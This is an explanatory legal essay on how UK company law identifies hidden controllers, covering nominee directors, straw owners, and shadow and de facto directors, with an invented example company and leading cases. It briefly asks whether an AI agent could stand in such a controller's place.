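# Shadow directors, nominee owners and straw men: how law finds hidden control of companies, and whether it could find an AI system in control

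## How someone can control a company without appearing in its records

A person has hidden control of a company when they decide what it does but its public records name other people. This practice is old and widespread, and much of it is lawful. It matters to anyone who needs to know who they are really dealing with, such as a creditor, a tax inspector, a spouse in a divorce or an official who enforces sanctions. Lawmakers have given these people several tools. Company law can treat the person who gives the orders as a director, registers record who ultimately owns companies, and sanctions law can freeze the assets of a business that a sanctioned person owns or controls. These tools all depend on a few ideas from ordinary company law.

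### Companies, shareholders and directors

A company is a legal person, which means the law treats it as able to hold rights and owe duties. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and run up debts. The leading English case is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896. Aron Salomon had turned his boot business into a company and held nearly all of its shares. When the company failed, the judges refused to make him pay its debts. The barrister John Wilson explains in *Stripping away the veil of deceit* that Mr Salomon and the company were legally separate, which was a radical idea at the time. Lawyers call this separation the corporate veil.

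Human beings have to act for a company. Its shareholders own it, in the sense that they hold the shares, collect any dividends and choose the directors. The directors make its decisions and sign its contracts. In a small company, one person is often both shareholder and director.

Companies House, the UK's corporate registry, publishes the names of directors and collects those of shareholders. Each company also has a register of its members, which is the Companies Act 2006's word for shareholders. Under Part 8 of the Act, a person who joins an existing company becomes a member by agreeing to be one and having their name on that register. The register therefore determines who the members are, according to *Nature of membership*, by the legal publisher LexisNexis. Neither the list of directors nor the list of members records someone who only gives the orders.

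In an invented company, Alder Trading Ltd, Ms Reed is the sole director and only registered shareholder. Mr Voss holds no office in Alder and no shares in his own name, but he makes every decision, including what Alder buys, whom it pays and when it borrows. Ms Reed signs what he sends her. Mr Voss is the hidden controller, and Ms Reed is his nominee, a person who holds an office or shares in their own name on behalf of someone else. If her purpose is to conceal him, she is also a straw man. If Alder trades in its own name to conceal that it acts for him, it is a front company.

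### Legal title and beneficial ownership

English law allows two people to own the same thing in different senses. Legal title is the ownership that goes with a name on a register and the power to transfer the asset. Beneficial ownership is the right to the asset's income and to the proceeds of any sale. Usually one person has both. When they are separate, the holder of the legal title is a trustee, and a court will make the trustee use the asset for the beneficial owner. If Ms Reed holds her Alder shares on trust for Mr Voss, she is the member of the company, but the dividends belong to him, and as a rule he can require her to transfer the shares to him.

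Anti-money-laundering rules use "beneficial owner" in a second sense, to mean the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever the registered owner is. Mr Voss could be Alder's beneficial owner in this sense without any trust, because control can be enough.

Controlling a company does not, however, mean owning what it owns. The Court of Appeal judges split over this in *Prest v Petrodel Resources*, a divorce case in which the husband controlled a group of companies that held the houses his wife wanted. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court pressed into lifting the veil on divorce* (2013) describes the disagreement. Lord Justice Thorpe reasoned that because Mr Prest controlled the companies that owned the properties, he also controlled the properties, and a judge could order him to see that his wife got them. Lord Justice Rimer relied on *Salomon* to reason that the companies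 had property of their own, and that Mr Prest's control over them did not change that.

The wife won in the Supreme Court, but on a narrower ground than Thorpe's. The judges found that the companies held the houses on trust for the husband. They said that such a trust would arise from the particular circumstances, not from his position as sole shareholder and controller. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), they relied partly on the companies' failure to co-operate, inferring that proper disclosure would have shown the husband to be the beneficial owner. The law firm CMS, in *Can the court ever pierce the corporate veil*, describes the facts that can lead a court to such a finding: the company paid only a nominal price, the controller supplied the purchase money, or the controller's family used the asset without paying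 much for it. So Mr Voss does not own Alder's warehouse just because he gives the company orders, but a court may decide that it was his from the start if his money bought it and he uses it rent-free.

### What ties a nominee to the controller

Ms Reed's powers are real, which puts Mr Voss at risk. As director and shareholder, she could sell the business or empty its account. *Signatures for Sale* (2022), a study by the political scientists Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes how controllers usually protect themselves. The controller formally gives up power over the company and then takes it back through private agreements. The agents who set up companies for clients tend to sell these agreements together.

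For the shares, Ms Reed signs a declaration of trust, a deed stating that she holds them for Mr Voss. This secures him the money from the shares and, through the shareholder's vote, the power to replace the director. The deed leaves almost no public trace. Section 126 of the *Companies Act 2006* bars companies in England and Wales or Northern Ireland from noting any trust on the register of members, and bars the registrar from receiving notice of one. The UK tax authority runs a register of trusts, but it doesn't cover all of them. Macfarlanes' *Trust Registration Service* lists certain trusts over securities among the common exclusions. Registers of beneficial owners are supposed to identify the person behind the nominee.

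A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person to act for another. It has ordinary uses, such as selling a house from abroad, but in a nominee arrangement it lets the hidden controller run the business and sign for the company. *How the nominee trick works*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reproduces part of one from 2005, in which a director living in Nevis handed control of a British Virgin Islands company back to its owner in Moscow. It covered every business matter, including contracts, debts, and opening and operating bank accounts. Some nominees also sign a promise to obey. One from 2010 reads "I shall only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners." These papers are private, and Nielson and Sharman report that share registers and company documents rarely if ever refer to a power of attorney. If a lawyer holds it, legal professional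 privilege may also protect it. But a bank or supplier that accepts Mr Voss's signature will probably ask to see his authority, and then a copy exists outside his control.

The undated resignation letter protects Mr Voss if Ms Reed becomes disloyal. She signs it when she takes office and leaves the date blank, so that he can remove her whenever he likes, or even make it look as if she left months ago. Until he uses it, the letter is the only record. Afterwards, the public register shows an ordinary resignation on the date he filled in. ICIJ describes the letter instead as a way for the nominee to avoid liability if trouble comes, though it says the letter only "supposedly" does this.

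Control can also come through the bank mandate, the company's instruction to its bank about who may operate the account. Whoever controls the account can pay the suppliers or refuse to, and can take the profits out. If Mr Voss puts himself on the mandate, he controls the money directly, but the bank has his name in its files, and banks are gatekeepers, firms that the law obliges to check who a client is. If only Ms Reed is on it, the bank's records lead to her, and Mr Voss has to rely on her or on a private authority from her. Providers differ in what they will arrange. Nielson and Sharman quote a Hong Kong firm that would not let its nominees open accounts, and another provider that offered ready-made companies with a nominee signatory already in place, so that the bank would never see the buyer.

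The two researchers also tried the service themselves. One of them formed an English company through an agent, who supplied a nominee director, a power of attorney and a signed, undated resignation. Owner and nominee each agreed to indemnify the other. The agent explained that the nominee's only role was to spare the owner from having to reveal his control. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets* found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Luther Denis, an IT worker in the Seychelles, received $250 a month to front more than 180 UK firms. He usually signed the side agreements and an undated resignation on the day each firm was formed. "We only sign papers but we do not take the decisions," he told reporters. Most of the firms in that investigation were limited partnerships, not companies. The reporters could name the people behind 60 of Denis's firms only because someone had leaked the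 agent's files.

Signed documents give an owner only limited control over a nominee. Nielson and Sharman describe a trade-off in which more secrecy means less control, since a nominee with no visible link to the controller is also harder to hold to account. The nominees who held the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos's money in Switzerland apparently kept much of it after his death, against his family's wishes. One lawyer defended the practice to the researchers by describing a nominee director who ignored an owner's ruinous instructions during the owner's mental breakdown and waited for him to recover. The nominee could do this because a nominee director is legally a director.

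Many nominee arrangements leave no written record. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a regulator's summary of international guidance, includes informal arrangements in which a relative, friend or employee stands in for the real owner. Spouses, children and business associates also appear as nominees in the FATF–Egmont Group's joint study, *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018). The study drew on 106 case studies from members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. James Ibori, a corrupt Nigerian state governor, listed his four-month-old child as a company director. If Ms Reed is Mr Voss's sister, or just needs the salary, she may do as he asks without signing anything.

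### Lawful and unlawful reasons

Nielson and Sharman think that many nominee arrangements, and probably most, are legal. In *Government consults on enhanced transparency for UK companies*, the law firm Stevens & Bolton gives the example of a parent company that puts its own people on a subsidiary's board, and adds that these directors owe the same statutory duties as any others. An investor may negotiate the right to appoint a director to watch over its stake. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) accepts that investors need such directors, though it recommends that governments license nominee directors and record whom they act for. Stockbrokers hold listed shares in their own names for clients because trades then settle more easily. Some countries require a local director, and Nielson and Sharman had to supply one when they formed companies in Australia and New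 Zealand.

Privacy is harder to judge as a reason for using a nominee. Nominee directors generally say they protect owners' legitimate privacy, and ICIJ accepts that the service is not in itself illegal. But one advertisement in *Signatures for Sale* offers to keep a client's business from an ex-spouse, a boss, sponging friends and the government. Some of these people may have no right to know about the business, but a tax office does, and so does an ex-spouse with a court order.

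People who want to defeat such rights use the same papers. Some want to pay less tax. English law taxes a company partly according to where it is managed, and residents of Sark, in the Channel Islands, used to act as directors of hundreds of companies about which they knew almost nothing, until a court decision in 1999 made this harder. Others want to hide assets from creditors, or to use a local citizen to hold land or a business that foreigners may not own. Others want to avoid sanctions. When Nielson and Sharman approached agents in the name of a man on the Magnitsky list of Russians accused of grave abuses, one agent proposed a company with a nominee director, a nominee shareholder and a nominee bank signatory, and asked for no proof of identity.

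A lawful nominee and an unlawful one can look alike on the register. The UK government proposed to make nominee directors register as such, and to make it a crime for directors to take formal steps to give up their powers. It dropped both ideas in 2014 and promised instead to make directors more aware of their duties, the law firm HSF Kramer reported in *UK Government's response on corporate transparency published* (2014). International pressure has grown since. The FATF now expects countries to take effective measures against the misuse of nominees, according to Chambers' *Transparency, licensing or prohibition*.

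### Four questions about Alder

A court or regulator examining Alder Trading must answer several separate questions, and the answer may not be the same person each time.

Ms Reed is the company's director on paper, but Mr Voss directs it in practice. Under UK law, someone in his position is a shadow director, a person on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to act.

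Ms Reed has legal title to the shares in Alder. Mr Voss is their beneficial owner if she holds them on trust for him, but he might have no stake and control Alder because she is loyal to him or afraid of him. The warehouse and the bank balance belong to Alder itself, at least to begin with.

Whoever ends up with the money benefits from the company. That may be Mr Voss, his daughter, or a lender who takes the profits as interest. An investigator works out who it is more from payments than from deeds.

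Alder owes its own debts, and Ms Reed owes the duties of a director whatever she has promised Mr Voss. The corporate veil protects him from liability unless a specific rule makes him liable. The person who fronts the company can therefore be the only one held liable. In 2009 Thai authorities found weapons from North Korea aboard a plane leased by a New Zealand company, SP Trading. Its sole director, Lu Zhang, had taken part-time work signing company papers and, by Nielson and Sharman's account, knew nothing of the arms. A court convicted her on 74 counts of making false statements on company forms but imposed no penalty. The agents who had supplied her name faced no charges.

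The same questions now arise about AI because AI agents, which use tools such as email, payments and code to carry out multi-step tasks, can take on parts of Mr Voss's role. An agent could choose what Alder buys and whom it pays while Ms Reed goes on signing. She would still be easy to find under company law, but the rules for reaching whoever is behind her rest on the assumption that it is a person.

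## Shadow directors and de facto directors in UK law

UK company law can treat someone as a director without a valid appointment if they are a shadow director or a de facto director. A shadow director works through the board, while a de facto director does a director's job himself. If Mr Voss tells Ms Reed to sign a lease for Alder and she signs it, he looks like a shadow director. If he negotiates the lease and signs it as though he ran the company, he looks like a de facto director. The difference can decide a case, because creditors have at least one important remedy against de facto directors that they don't have against shadow directors.

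### The wording of section 251

Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director. The key phrases in the definition are "directions or instructions", "the directors" and "accustomed to act".

This wording is much older than the Act. Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, traces it to the Companies (Particulars as to Directors) Act 1917, which did not use the term "shadow director". The 1917 Act was about disclosure. A company that had to give particulars of its directors could not leave out the person whose orders they followed. Parliament later used the same wording to impose liability, and the Insolvency Act 1986 and the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 each define the term separately.

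The "person" can be a company or a human being, and a common example is a parent company that runs its subsidiary. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has asked in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* whether an AI bot could also be such a person.

The line between advice and "directions or instructions" is blurred, although the statutory phrase sounds stronger. Section 251 exempts a person whose advice the directors follow if he gives it in a professional capacity. Parliament would hardly have needed that exemption if advice could never count. So Alder's solicitor does not become a shadow director by advising on a lease, but a friend of Ms Reed's who gives her the same advice every week might.

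"The directors" means the board acting as a body. An outsider who controls one director out of five is not a shadow director, because he can't determine what the company does. "Accustomed" means that the board must follow the outsider's instructions habitually. Witney points out that following them once, or even occasionally, is not enough.

The section has three other exceptions. A person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors follow instructions or advice that he gives under a power in legislation, as a regulator might, or because they follow guidance from a government minister. The third exception protects parent companies, but only from the rules in three chapters of the Act: the general duties of directors, the transactions that need shareholders' approval, and contracts with a sole shareholder who is also a director. It doesn't cover liability for wrongful trading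 under the Insolvency Act, so a parent that keeps a hopeless subsidiary going can still have to pay.

The word "only" limits all of these exceptions. An accountant who advises Alder on tax and also decides which suppliers it pays cannot rely on the exception for professional advice, because the board also obeys him on matters unrelated to that advice.

### What a claimant has to prove

The modern case law begins with *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd*, reported in 1994. Hydrodam's only appointed directors were two companies in the Channel Islands. Eagle Trust plc owned Hydrodam through other subsidiaries. When Hydrodam failed, its liquidator, the person who winds up a company for its creditors, sued fourteen defendants, including Eagle Trust and all of its directors. Mr Justice Millett struck out the claims against two of those directors at their request. The UK Supreme Court discussed the case in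 2010 and noted that the liquidator had neither alleged nor produced evidence of anything that would make either man a director of Hydrodam.

Millett set out four things that a claimant must prove: who the company's directors are, whether validly appointed or de facto; that the defendant, alone or with others, told those directors how to act; that they did as they were told; and that they were accustomed to doing so. Identifying the directors matters because a shadow director acts through them. If Ms Reed did nothing and Mr Voss forged her signature, he would be running Alder himself rather than directing her, and the claimant would have to argue that he was a de facto director.

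Millett also said that if Eagle Trust's directors had instructed Hydrodam's directors while acting as Eagle Trust's board, Eagle Trust, rather than its directors, would have been the shadow director. Mr Voss might use this to protect himself by forming a holding company, becoming its director and sending Ms Reed her instructions on its notepaper.

The Court of Appeal read the definition more broadly in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000). The government wanted to disqualify two men, John Deverell and Peter Hopkins, as shadow directors of a failed company. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge looked for a board in a "subservient role" that did what the shadow director told it and exercised no substantial judgment of its own. The Court of Appeal thought this too strict. CMS Law-Now's *Shadow directors a wider definition* (2000) says the basic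 requirement after the appeal is real influence over the company's affairs, except by professional advisers. That influence need not cover everything the company does. The case summary *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* mentions corporate governance and finance as the areas that particularly matter.

Lord Justice Morritt, who gave the main judgment, also held that neither side has to think of the communications as instructions. Mr Voss might write "I would pay the landlord first, if I were you", and both he and Ms Reed might regard this as a suggestion, but a court can still find that he was directing her if she always does what he suggests. Evidence that a board has given up its own judgment helps to prove the case, but after *Deverell* a claimant doesn't always need it.

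A shadow director also does not have to hide. Millett had described him as someone who "lurks in the shadows" and denies being a director, but Morritt thought such metaphors could mislead. In *Re Kaytech International plc*, a 1999 appeal, Lord Justice Robert Walker observed that the influence may be concealed, open or a mixture of both.

### Majorities, lenders and suppliers

*Ultraframe v Fielding*, in 2005, was a dispute over the patents and other rights of an insolvent company. One issue was whether Mr Fielding, who claimed that two of the companies involved owed him money, had also been a director of them. According to Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors*, the judge, Mr Justice Lewison, found that Mr Fielding became a de facto director of both companies in January 1999 but was never a shadow director of either.

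Lewison accepted that, to be a shadow director, an outsider must control at least a governing majority of the board. He approved two earlier rulings to this effect, including *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, in which Mr Justice Hart had required control of "all the directors, or at least a consistent majority of them". On that wording, an outsider who won over different directors at each meeting would probably not be a shadow director, even if he got his way every time.

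Lewison also looked at lenders. A bank that threatens to call in its loan can influence a struggling company more than any director can. But Witney reports that in each earlier case Lewison considered, the court had refused to find the lender a shadow director. In one, *Re PTZFM Ltd*, the lenders had been "acting in defence of their own interests", and the board had been free to accept or reject their offer. Lewison concluded that a lender may attach conditions to its support.

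The Australian courts applied similar reasoning to the computer company Apple. Australia has its own statute, so the decision does not bind a UK court, but the facts are a good test of how much pressure a creditor can apply. In 2000 six retailers of Apple products merged to form Buzzle Operations. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) reports that Apple advised on the structure of the merger and on Buzzle's financial systems, and took a charge over Buzzle's assets as security for stock supplied on credit. By November Buzzle was insolvent, though it continued to trade. Apple appointed receivers the following March. Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows* reports that Buzzle's liquidators later claimed that Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, had been shadow directors and were liable for insolvent trading.

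The liquidators lost at trial and again, in 2011, in the New South Wales Court of Appeal. According to Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed*, the appeal court reasoned that not everyone whose advice a board usually follows is a shadow director. Someone with a genuine interest of their own, such as a bank or mortgagee, does not become one merely because the board tends to give way to them. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* explains that directors who decide that compliance is best for the company have made the decision themselves. A liquidator must therefore show that the directors had stopped asking whether the payments were good for the company. This is hard to prove because a frightened board that still asked that question might make exactly the same payments.

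An English investor had similar success in *Smithton v Naggar* (2014). Hobart, which later sued under the name Smithton, was a joint venture. vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors* explains that Dawnay Day International held just over half the votes and Hobart's managers held the rest. Mr Naggar was Dawnay Day's chairman and was connected with several of Hobart's main clients, but neither the joint venture agreement nor Hobart's applications to its regulators named him as a director. The trial judge found that he was neither a de facto nor a shadow director. According to Walker Morris, the judge accepted that a creditor may protect his own interests without necessarily becoming a shadow director. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2014), a blog post from the day of the appeal judgment, records that Lady Justice Arden saw no basis for setting the findings aside.

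### De facto directors and the *Holland* case

For almost 150 years "de facto director" meant someone whose appointment was defective or had run out. In an 1880 case, two men named Coventry and Dixon had acted as directors without owning the hundred shares that the company's rules required. They could not escape liability by arguing that they were unqualified.

The courts extended the idea in the 1980s to people whom nobody had appointed. In *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors* a man resigned as a director and stayed on as production manager. When the only remaining director absconded to the United States, he took over running the company. The judge treated him as a director for disqualification purposes, because Parliament had been concerned with how people behaved when they acted as directors.

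Judges have never settled on one test for whether someone is a de facto director. They ask whether he did things that only a director can properly do, whether he acted on an equal footing with the real directors, whether he had the financial information on which to base major decisions, and whether the company presented him as a director. His actions matter more than his title. In one case, a "deputy managing director" held that title only as a courtesy. In another, a consultant had negotiated with creditors and done part of a finance director's work, but the judge gave him the benefit of the doubt because he might have done all of this as a consultant.

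Control over money is stronger evidence. *Re Mea Corporation* concerned two men, Mr Aviss and Mr Berry, and three insolvent companies. Mr Berry was not formally a director of any of them. According to the judgment on The National Archives website, Mr Aviss was on record as a director of one, although he said he hadn't realised it. The two men controlled how the companies used their trading income and which trade creditors they paid. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* reports that this made them directors or shadow directors, and that the judge found them unfit to manage a company.

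In the leading case, *HM Revenue and Customs v Holland; Re Paycheck Services 3 Ltd* (2010), the UK Supreme Court split three to two over a man who had made all the decisions through a company. Michael Holland and his wife managed the tax affairs of contractors, mainly in information technology. They spread the contractors over 42 companies, each small enough to pay corporation tax at a reduced rate. The sole director of all 42 was another company, Paycheck Directors, whose directors were the Hollands.

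The scheme failed because tax law treated Mr Holland as controlling all 42 companies, which made them liable for tax at the higher rate. They had already paid dividends without keeping enough money to cover that tax. On 18 August 2004 a senior barrister advised that the companies would ultimately lose, but they went on paying dividends until October. They ended up about £3.5 million short, and the tax authority, HMRC, was their only creditor.

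HMRC sued under section 212 of the Insolvency Act, which lets a creditor ask the court to make a company's officers restore money they have misapplied. Officers under that section include de facto directors but not shadow directors. The section on wrongful trading does cover shadow directors, but Fieldfisher's *What is a de facto director* notes that such provisions may require the liquidator to bring the claim. HMRC therefore had to prove that Mr Holland was a de facto director of the 42 companies.

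The trial judge found that Mr Holland was a de facto director of the companies because he had in fact directed their affairs, and held him liable for the dividends from 23 August onwards. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal. HMRC's barrister argued that Mr Holland had done everything, from taking the decisions to carrying them out. Lord Hope reasoned that Mr Holland had done nothing beyond his job as a director of Paycheck Directors, so his acts were the acts of Paycheck Directors. He thought that a test of who was a company's "guiding spirit" would create too much uncertainty for people who sit on the boards of corporate directors. Lord Collins added that it was for Parliament to extend the law this far.

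Lord Walker, who dissented with Lord Clarke, called this kind of reasoning the "most arid formalism". Bankruptcy and Insolvency's *Holland (Respondent) v The Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs (Appellant)* (2010), a practitioner's blog post, sides with the dissenters because their approach fits the realities of insolvency better. The criticism has force, because if Mr Holland had done the same things with no company in between, he would very probably have been a de facto director, and the creditor's loss would have been the same. The majority's answer is that Mr Holland used a structure Parliament then expressly permitted, in which one company is the sole director of another.

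Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 has since ruled out that structure by requiring every company to have at least one human director. The law firm Fieldfisher suggests that this may make shadow directorship easier to establish, because there is now always an individual who can become accustomed to acting on another's instructions.

### What a shadow director is liable for

Wrongful trading is the main financial risk. Under section 214 of the Insolvency Act, a director is liable if he knew, or ought to have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation, and did not then take every step he should have taken to limit the creditors' losses. The court can order him to contribute to the company's assets. The section expressly includes shadow directors because, as Millett explained in *Hydrodam*, liability should fall on those who were in a position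 to protect the creditors.

A court can also disqualify a shadow director from running companies. In 2015 Parliament extended this power to anyone whose instructions led to the misconduct for which a director was disqualified. Instructions to one director are enough, so the claimant does not have to show that the person instructed a governing majority of the board.

For ten years it was unclear whether shadow directors also owe the general duties of a director, such as loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest. In *Ultraframe* Lewison held that they usually don't owe fiduciary duties, which are duties to put the company's interests before one's own. He reasoned that a person takes on these duties by undertaking to be loyal, and that someone who only influences the board from outside hasn't done so. The difficulty is that few people who hide behind a board would promise it their loyalty.

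Mr Justice Newey made roughly that point in *Vivendi v Richards* in 2013. He agreed that the duties depend on an assumption of responsibility, but said a court should judge this from what the person did, whatever he privately intended. Someone who sets out to direct a company's affairs has assumed responsibility at least for the directions he gives, and will normally owe a duty of good faith in relation to them.

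As enacted in 2006, section 170(5) of the Companies Act left the question to the judges by applying the general duties to shadow directors only so far as the case law did. Since 26 May 2015 the subsection has applied them "where and to the extent they are capable of so applying". Witney thinks this goes further than Newey did, because the new wording is not limited to the directions that the shadow director gives. He gives the example of conflicts of interest. An appointed director who wants to take up a business opportunity can ask the other directors for consent, or may have permission in the company's articles. A shadow director would usually have neither, and it would be odd for him to get consent from a board that follows his instructions. He might then have to hand over profits from a venture unconnected with anything he told the board to do.

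The government said that courts could still consider each case on its facts and draw on the earlier decisions. The earlier law still matters for older events. In *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others*, a case about a company that had gone into liquidation in 2008, Morgan (2018) wrote two paragraphs on the duties of a validly appointed director and twenty-one on those of a shadow director.

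### The case against Mr Voss

Suppose Alder fails and owes its suppliers money, and a liquidator wants Mr Voss to contribute. The liquidator can easily meet the requirement to show control of a majority of the board, because Ms Reed is the only director. In *Re Unisoft*, one of the rulings that Lewison approved, Mr Justice Harman said that an outsider may well be a shadow director if a sole director acts as his "cat's paw". The liquidator's difficulty is proving that she did, and he would want as much of the following evidence as possible.

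- Alder's filings and board minutes, which show that Ms Reed was the director and whether anybody else acted as one.
- Mr Voss's emails and messages to her, along with any documents he sent for signature. The liquidator would match each one to the payment, contract or loan that followed.
- Enough examples, over a long enough period, to show a habit. The dates matter, since Mr Voss has to have been a shadow director at the time when he should have acted to protect creditors.
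- Evidence of how much Ms Reed decided for herself. Did she see the accounts? Did she ever refuse an instruction, or change one?
- Bank records that show who released payments and who chose which creditors to pay.
- The recollections of suppliers, staff and the company's accountant about whom they dealt with. In *Instant Access* the claimant relied on the defendant's part in recruitment, financial reporting and instructing the company's professional advisers, according to Maitland Chambers' *Instant Access Properties Ltd (in liquidation) v Bradley John Rosser*.
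- Any private agreements between the two of them, such as a power of attorney, a promise to obey or an undated resignation letter.
- Alder's financial position month by month, and what Mr Voss knew of it.

The private agreements are weaker evidence than the emails, though they would probably still impress a judge. They show that Mr Voss could control Alder, but the legal test is whether he did. In a 2006 disqualification case, the government argued that Mr Nuttall was a de facto director of a company because he owned and controlled its corporate director. He had taken no step in the company's affairs, and the judge held that being in a position to act was not enough. A power of attorney that Mr Voss never used would be weak evidence for the same reason. Shareholders' agreements can also matter. Morr & Co's *Shedding light on shadow directors in corporate governance* (2024) describes a 2023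 judgment, *Aston Risk Management Ltd v Jones*, in which the court dealt with the meaning of such agreements and the limits of directors' responsibilities.

A careful liquidator would claim in the alternative that Mr Voss was a shadow director or a de facto director, and state which facts support each claim. In *Hydrodam*, Millett objected to a claim that did not distinguish between the two, because he thought a person could not be both in most cases. Later judges have been less strict. Lord Collins accepted in *Holland* that the distinction had worn away, since a person may take a company's major decisions by giving instructions to its appointed directors. Mr Voss might well have both instructed Ms Reed by email about the lease and dealt with the bank himself.

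Ms Reed's testimony would be valuable but open to attack, because she might hope to reduce her own liability as a director by saying that she only followed orders. Mr Voss would answer that he was a friend giving advice or a lender protecting his loan. The advice defence is weak after *Deverell* unless he is a professional adviser. The lender defence is better if he really did lend Alder money and Ms Reed could have refused his terms, but it would not explain decisions unrelated to the loan, such as his choice of office furniture.

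### Is the test too hard to meet?

Witney considers it "quite hard" for a person to become a shadow director, and he expects that a well-advised outsider will rarely do so. Some respondents to a 2013 government consultation suggested that control of a single director should be enough to make someone a shadow director. They were tentative because an investor in a joint venture often appoints one director and expects him to listen. The government considered the idea and dropped it.

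Lenders and investors have the opposite worry. A shareholder in a company that is running out of money may send an observer to board meetings and offer help with a rescue plan. If its lawyers warn that a court might call this "directions or instructions", it may stay away, and a lender given the same warning may recall its loan. Witney argues that the 2015 change made this worse, because investors will accept a small risk of owing limited duties but not of owing duties whose extent nobody knows. He discloses that he helped the private equity industry's trade association respond to the government's consultations, which is a reason for some caution about his view.

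The case law gives lenders less to fear than this suggests. The creditors and investors in *PTZFM*, *Buzzle* and *Smithton* all won, and Law360's *UK Court Sheds Light On De Facto And Shadow Directors* (2014) suggested that *Smithton* might reassure investors who take an active part in their companies. Mayer Brown's *Appeal court guidance on de facto directors* (2014) notes that courts have found shadow directors several times, while the bar for de facto directors remains high. But strong authority supports a lender that only sets conditions and leaves the board free to refuse them. The more reasonable complaint is that the scope of the duties after 2015 is uncertain, and Parliament could address that without changing the definition. The 2015 Act already lets ministers make regulations that adapt the duties for shadow directors or exclude some of them.

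The majority rule protects outsiders who deal with a real board of several people. It gives little protection to someone who hides behind a sole nominee director, so changing the rule to require control of only one director would not have helped Alder's liquidator. He would struggle to prove who was in control, because the controller gave his orders by telephone and the director will not talk.

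## The person in front: nominee directors and straw owners

If Alder's liquidator cannot prove who gave Ms Reed her orders, he can still sue her, because she owes a director's duties even if she knew nothing about the business. A straw owner, who holds shares or property for someone else, is harder to deal with because courts often treat the ownership as real. Some countries have therefore made it a crime to act as a front at all.

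### Why obeying orders is no defence

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to exercise independent judgment. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this codifies an older rule against directors subordinating their powers to the will of others. A director may take advice, and may delegate work if the company's constitution allows it, but she may not leave the decisions to someone else and just sign.

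The section has two exceptions. A director may follow an agreement that the company itself has properly made, even if it restricts her future choices, and she may act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. A nominee's private promise to obey fits neither. Ms Reed makes that promise to Mr Voss in her own name, so Alder is not a party to it. Mr Voss could write his right to give orders into Alder's articles of association, but companies file their articles at Companies House, where anyone can read them. Both exceptions apply only to the duty of independent judgment, so Ms Reed would still have to take reasonable care and act in good faith for Alder's benefit.

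The courts had taken a strict view of nominees long before the Act. *Selangor United Rubber Estates v Cradock (No 3)*, decided in 1968, concerned a businessman, Mr Cradock, who bought 79 per cent of the stock of a cash-rich shell company with the company's own money. On 25 April 1958 the company's board resolved to lend £232,500 to a firm called Woodstock at 8 per cent interest. Woodstock lent the money to Mr Cradock at 9 per cent, and this loan covered the £195,000 he needed to buy the stock.

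Two of the company's directors, Mr Barlow-Lawson and Mr Jacob, denied knowing what the money was for. Jacob worked for Cradock. Barlow-Lawson, the chairman, told the court that he had trusted everybody at the meeting and had not really known what was happening. Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas found that both men had joined the board to do exactly as Cradock told them. In the extracts published by Tax Management India (1968), he calls them "puppets which had no movement apart from the strings". He also held that a director who acts at an outsider's direction, without using any discretion, is taken to know what the outsider knows about the transaction.

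Most nominees in ordinary business, such as a director whom an investor appoints to watch its stake, are less passive than this. Lord Denning saw nothing wrong with such an appointment, provided the director was free to use his best judgment for the company. But he thought the arrangement was "beyond doubt unlawful" if the director had to follow the investor's directions.

The Privy Council considered appointments of this kind in *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990). This London court hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Its rulings carry great weight in English courts but don't usually bind them. In this case, a bank had appointed two directors to a New Zealand company that took deposits from the public. The company failed, and the trustee for its depositors sued the directors and the bank for negligence.

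The two men did their board work in the bank's time and at its expense. As Stevens (2019) explains in a law journal note, they nevertheless had to ignore the bank's interests and wishes when they acted as directors, and could not rely on its instructions as a defence. But appointing and paying them did not by itself make the bank liable for their breaches. This protects someone who appoints a nominee and then leaves him alone, but offers much less protection to someone who gives him orders.

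### When the person giving the orders has to pay

In the Privy Council case *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015), the controllers did give orders. IAMF, a Bahamian investment fund, held money raised from depositors in Ecuador. Its only director was Michael Taylor, an accountant, who received 2,500 Bahamian dollars a year. In July 1995 Luis Ortega, whose family controlled the Ecuadorian company Conticorp, sent Mr Taylor a letter naming five people who could give him "full instructions" about the fund. The instructions came from Ecuador through Ansbacher, a merchant bank that administered the fund for $50,000 a year.

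The Ortegas also controlled an Ecuadorian bank that was running out of money. In three transactions between December 1995 and March 1996, the fund gave Conticorp loans and shares with a face value of more than $190 million. In return, the fund received shares, or certificates representing shares, in the bank's parent company. The price was about $480 a share in December, $769 in January and $602 in March. Nobody bargained on the fund's behalf, and the shares it received turned out to be worthless.

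The trial judge found that Mr Taylor had broken his duty but cleared the Ortegas. The Bahamian Court of Appeal thought that Mr Taylor had done nothing wrong either. The Privy Council disagreed with both courts. Lord Mance said that a nominee director cannot surrender his discretion "however paltry the amount he may be paid". Mr Taylor had to understand the fund's affairs and think about its interests himself, so he would have been in breach even if every instruction had been good for the fund. Whether the fund lost money affected only what it could claim.

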